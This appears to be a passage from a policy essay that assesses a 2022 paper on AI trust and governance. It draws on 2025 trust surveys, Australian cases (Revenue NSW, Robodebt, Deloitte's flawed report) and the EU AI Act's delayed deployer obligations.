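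Two results from these 17 countries support the 2022 paper. Views on whether the law was adequate showed no overall change, so the dissatisfaction lasted. There was also no discernible change in how well people said they understood AI, or in how often they recognised it in common applications, even though ChatGPT had made AI front-page news in the meantime. Across all 47 countries, 90% of people used social media, but half did not know that it relies on AI. Using a chatbot evidently doesn't teach people where else they are dealing with AI, so the paper was right to treat low awareness as a problem that would not solve itself.

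Assurance mechanisms also became more important as a basis for trust in all 17 countries. In the full 2025 sample, four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had them. The 2020 figures were much lower, at 57–66%, but they came from a different set of countries, covered a different list of mechanisms, and measured willingness to use AI rather than to trust it.

Many people use AI without trusting it. In 2025, 66% of people used AI regularly and on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries, employees' use of AI at work rose over the same two years in which trust fell. Gillespie and colleagues explain this by noting that people rate AI's technical ability more highly than its safety or its effects on society, and so use it for the benefits despite their doubts. This is plausible, but it weakens a commercial argument for voluntary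 good behaviour, that companies will lose customers if the public distrusts their AI.

The 2025 survey comes closer to measuring harm than the 2020 one. Among people who had experience with the kind of AI they were asked about, 43% had suffered or witnessed negative outcomes, ranging from inaccurate results to lost privacy. These are still personal reports, and the figure combines people who suffered a problem with people who only witnessed one. Unfair treatment through bias was among the outcomes people reported least, at about a third. Bias may be less common than inaccuracy, or people may notice it less.

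The new data do not settle the choice between law and outside checks either. Of the respondents, 76% supported international regulation, 71% co-regulation by government and industry, and 69% national regulation. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, add that people typically preferred national regulation and co-regulation to self-regulation by industry or to a separate AI regulator. But respondents could endorse every option, as they could with the assurance mechanisms in 2020, and in almost all the countries a majority endorsed every form of regulation, including self-regulation.

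But confidence in organisations varied a great deal. People had high confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in governments. In advanced economies they also had less confidence in industry and large technology companies. The 2022 paper groups all of these as AI-deploying organisations, but the public plainly distinguishes between them. Public confidence is also not a reliable sign of good conduct. The Royal Free mishandled patient records, even though it is a healthcare institution, one of the types people trust most.

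For the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues built a model of trust similar to their 2023 one and again found that institutions mattered most. This time, the strongest driver combined the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with the belief that organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest. This result is more favourable to the 2022 paper than the 2020 model was, because organisations are now part of the strongest driver. But combining the two beliefs makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the effect. The 2025 survey was also a one-off, like the first, so it can't rule out that a generally trusting outlook underlies all the answers.

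Most respondents in 2025 were unaware of any law or government policy that applied to AI in their country, so many who called the law adequate or inadequate were giving a general impression of whether anyone was in charge. A government could pass an excellent statute and see no change in trust because few people had heard of it.

The European Union's AI Act offers a rough test. Gillespie and colleagues compared people in countries covered by the Act with people in other advanced economies, and found no difference in how aware they were of regulation or how adequate they thought it was. The Act formally entered into force in August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, about two weeks after the survey closed.

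## What organisations and lawmakers have done since

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey claimed that organisations fall short of the principles they profess and that law alone will not close the gap. Evidence gathered since 2022 supports the first claim fairly well. The second is harder to judge because the law most relevant to it does not yet apply.

### AI at work

In the 2025 global survey of more than 32,000 employees, 58% used AI intentionally at work (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Only 47% had received any AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Of those who used AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it and 57% had hidden their use. More than half had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

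The true share of workplaces with a policy may be above 40%, because employees don't know about every policy their employer has, though a policy they don't know about won't change what they do.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* adds that 70% used free public tools, while 42% used tools that their employer provided. Almost half admitted to breaking company policies, for example by uploading sensitive information to a public chatbot. That is more than the 40% who reported a policy on generative AI, perhaps because breaches of older confidentiality rules also count.

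These findings show a problem that Curtis and colleagues missed because they assumed that an organisation decides to deploy an AI system and then governs it well or badly. When an employee pastes a client's file into a chatbot without telling anyone, the organisation is using AI that neither it nor the public knows about, so it cannot test or monitor the tool.

The evidence for training, the obvious remedy, is incomplete. Employees with AI training use AI more, trust it more and report larger gains in efficiency, but these findings don't show that they check its output more carefully.

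### What managers report

The Responsible AI Index, a survey by the Australian research firm Fifth Quadrant, measures organisations' practices more directly. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people responsible for developing and deploying AI in their organisations (*Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary*, 2025). According to HRD's *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*, the index scores each organisation on 45 practices in five areas: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, and explainability and contestability. These areas overlap heavily with the European principles that Curtis and colleagues relied on.

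In 2025, 12% of organisations reached the top level, "leading", a slightly larger share than the year before. The average score in 2024 was 44 out of 100, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), and the weakest group had adopted four or five practices on average. The first index, in 2021, rated 8% of organisations "mature", according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, but it used different categories, so the 8% and 12% figures don't show a trend.

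Many organisations also overestimated their own maturity, according to *Responsible AI Index 2025 Released* (2025). This is close to the gap Curtis and colleagues described. Actual maturity is probably lower than the scores, because managers answered for their own organisations and nobody inspected their systems. However, Fifth Quadrant sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits if organisations think they need to improve.

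More encouragingly for the paper, organisations that used AI for high-risk purposes applied safeguards at nearly double the rate of those with low-risk uses, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*. Because Australia has no general AI statute, this suggests that some organisations take more care when more is at stake. The pattern could also arise because banks and hospitals already have their own regulators.

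### Revenue NSW

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, did much of what Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey recommend. All three have since helped to document this in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026).

Revenue NSW can issue a garnishee order, which takes an unpaid debt straight from the debtor's bank account. After the agency automated these orders, the number issued rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of them succeeded, and the software took no account of whether people could afford to lose the money. Complaints surged, and the New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates public bodies, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman found that full automation was unlawful because the decision required human judgement.

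In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model to find people whose accounts it should not garnishee. The model compares each debtor with people already known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address, amount owed and time in prison, and removes close matches from the garnishee list. A case worker then contacts the person and may offer an alternative to payment, such as a drug rehabilitation programme. Staff can overrule the model at any point.

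The developers chose decision trees over neural networks so they could trace the reasons for each prediction. They also kept the working version fixed while a second version continued learning in the background. At least every three months, staff compared the two and replaced the working version only if the new one was more accurate and still explainable.

Complaints fell by 87%. The Ombudsman attributed the fall to the model and closed the investigation. But Revenue NSW had also protected a minimum bank balance from 2016, introduced human oversight of garnishee orders in 2019 and created the alternatives to payment, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. Smith and colleagues chose the case because the system already had a good reputation, and for privacy reasons they could not identify and interview the debtors.

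The model's reported accuracy of 96% is also less impressive than it sounds. Revenue NSW had over 3 million customers and considered about 46,000 of them, or 1.5%, vulnerable. If the accuracy figure covers all customers, a model that never flagged anyone would score 98.5%. The number of vulnerable people the model misses would be more useful. Smith and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes cannot harm debtors because it only stops orders. That is true of someone it protects by mistake, but a vulnerable person it overlooks may still lose money, although she is no worse off than she would be without the model.

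Revenue NSW carried out most of the paper's recommendations, including regular monitoring, independent audits and the involvement of legal experts, case workers and outside advocates. It even asked for legal changes that reduced its own powers. But it began this work under pressure from the press and an Ombudsman applying existing law. The pressure arose because people notice when money disappears from their bank account, even if they know nothing about the software responsible. Job applicants wrongly rejected by software have no similar sign that something went wrong.

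### Robodebt

Smith and colleagues compare Revenue NSW with Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's federal welfare agency started in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments. Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore wrongly calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and send her a debt notice. She would have to prove that she did not owe the money.

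Better internal governance could have prevented this. Staff could easily have found the error by testing the method on a few hundred old cases with known outcomes. But the agency wanted to recover money, and its leaders dismissed warnings that the scheme was unlawful. They claimed that staff had discretion over the results, although staff had instructions to accept the calculations. The scheme ran for three years despite ample evidence that it was inaccurate.

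More rules would not have been enough, because Robodebt already broke the law. An AI statute might not have covered it. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and Robodebt applied fixed arithmetic. Australia lacked anyone outside the agency who could stop the scheme early. Internal checks and outside rules were both necessary, and the outside rules needed faster enforcement.

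Curtis and colleagues' policy levers don't fit Robodebt well, because the government that should have applied the pressure was also the organisation using the system, and it stood to gain from the errors. In such cases the pressure has to come from courts, ombudsmen and others who don't answer to the ministers in charge.

### Deloitte

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte apologised for AI-generated errors in a report for which the Australian government had agreed to pay A$440,000. The report reviewed a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. According to an Associated Press article that October, it cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a judge in a Robodebt case. A University of Sydney researcher spotted the errors, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

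Internal governance alone would have prevented this, because someone only had to look up the references. Deloitte used AI output without evaluating it, as some employees in the global survey did, and charged for the work.

A disclosure rule would have given the department only limited protection. Since August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. But DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that the duty covers only text that no human has had editorial control over. Consultants who had edited the report without checking its references could probably have relied on that exception. The department could have protected itself better with a contract that required disclosure of AI use and a check of every source.

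### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act separates developers and users of AI, whom Curtis and colleagues treated alike. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Either can be a public body.

Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The table draws on the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

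| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Put the system through a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark | Assess the effects on fundamental rights (public services, and some lenders and insurers) |
| Data | Meet quality standards for training and test data | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Tell the deployer what oversight the system needs | Assign trained people with the authority to act |
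| Records | Keep technical documentation, and any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Correct the system | Suspend use if there is a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| People affected | Give the deployer the information it needs | Tell workers, and people about whom the system helps to make decisions (not for AI in products) |

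This solves much of the problem in the earlier example of the hospital's skin cancer model, because neither the developer nor the hospital can assume that the other has done everything. The developer has to train and test the model on suitable data. The hospital has to monitor how it performs on patients, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous.

A deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on the full duties of a provider. If a recruiter does this without telling anyone, the employer may not find out until something goes wrong.

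The Act would require the employer in the invented CV-screening example to tell applicants about the software. Notice alone did little in that example, but the provider's duties should help more because they aim to reduce the error rate.

### The postponement

Hardly any of the duties in the table apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table combines the text of the Omnibus with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

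| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the start of enforcement for the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
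| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay supports Curtis and colleagues' claim that law is slow, though not quite for the reason they gave. They worried that technology would advance faster than legislation. Here the statute was ready, but the technical standards for complying with it were late, and so were the national bodies that assess and supervise providers.

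Lawmakers also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller businesses, but it seems odd to relax this duty when fewer than half of employees worldwide report any AI training.

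Another provision gives private organisations a reason to buy early. The high-risk duties will cover a system already in use when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that installs CV-screening software before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design alone may never come under them. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

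### Australia and the American states

Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and then dropped them, which Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relies on existing law, including privacy, consumer protection and workplace law (MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*). The government also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute (MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025). The institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026, when Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) wrote in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that transparency in the public sector had so far been poor.

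That makes Australia a reasonable test of how much organisations will do to use AI responsibly without a dedicated AI law. The Responsible AI Index suggests that only a minority will do a lot. The test is imperfect because Australian organisations still have to obey general law, and some may have prepared for the guardrails before the government abandoned them.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for a different group, the large companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that California has required these developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.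 Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of these three laws would have helped the people in the Australian cases. The government agencies ran systems built for their own purposes, and Deloitte's mistake was to publish a chatbot's output without checking it. A safer frontier model might have invented fewer references, but it would not have stopped a welfare agency from averaging people's incomes. Some American rules do apply to deployers, such as New York City's requirement that employers commission a bias audit before they use automated hiring tools.

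Curtis and colleagues were therefore right to focus on the organisations that use AI, and laws aimed at frontier developers are no substitute for scrutiny of those organisations. But outsiders exposed the harm in all three Australian cases, and Revenue NSW reformed only after they did. Deployers need someone else to check their work, but such checks are still voluntary for most of them.
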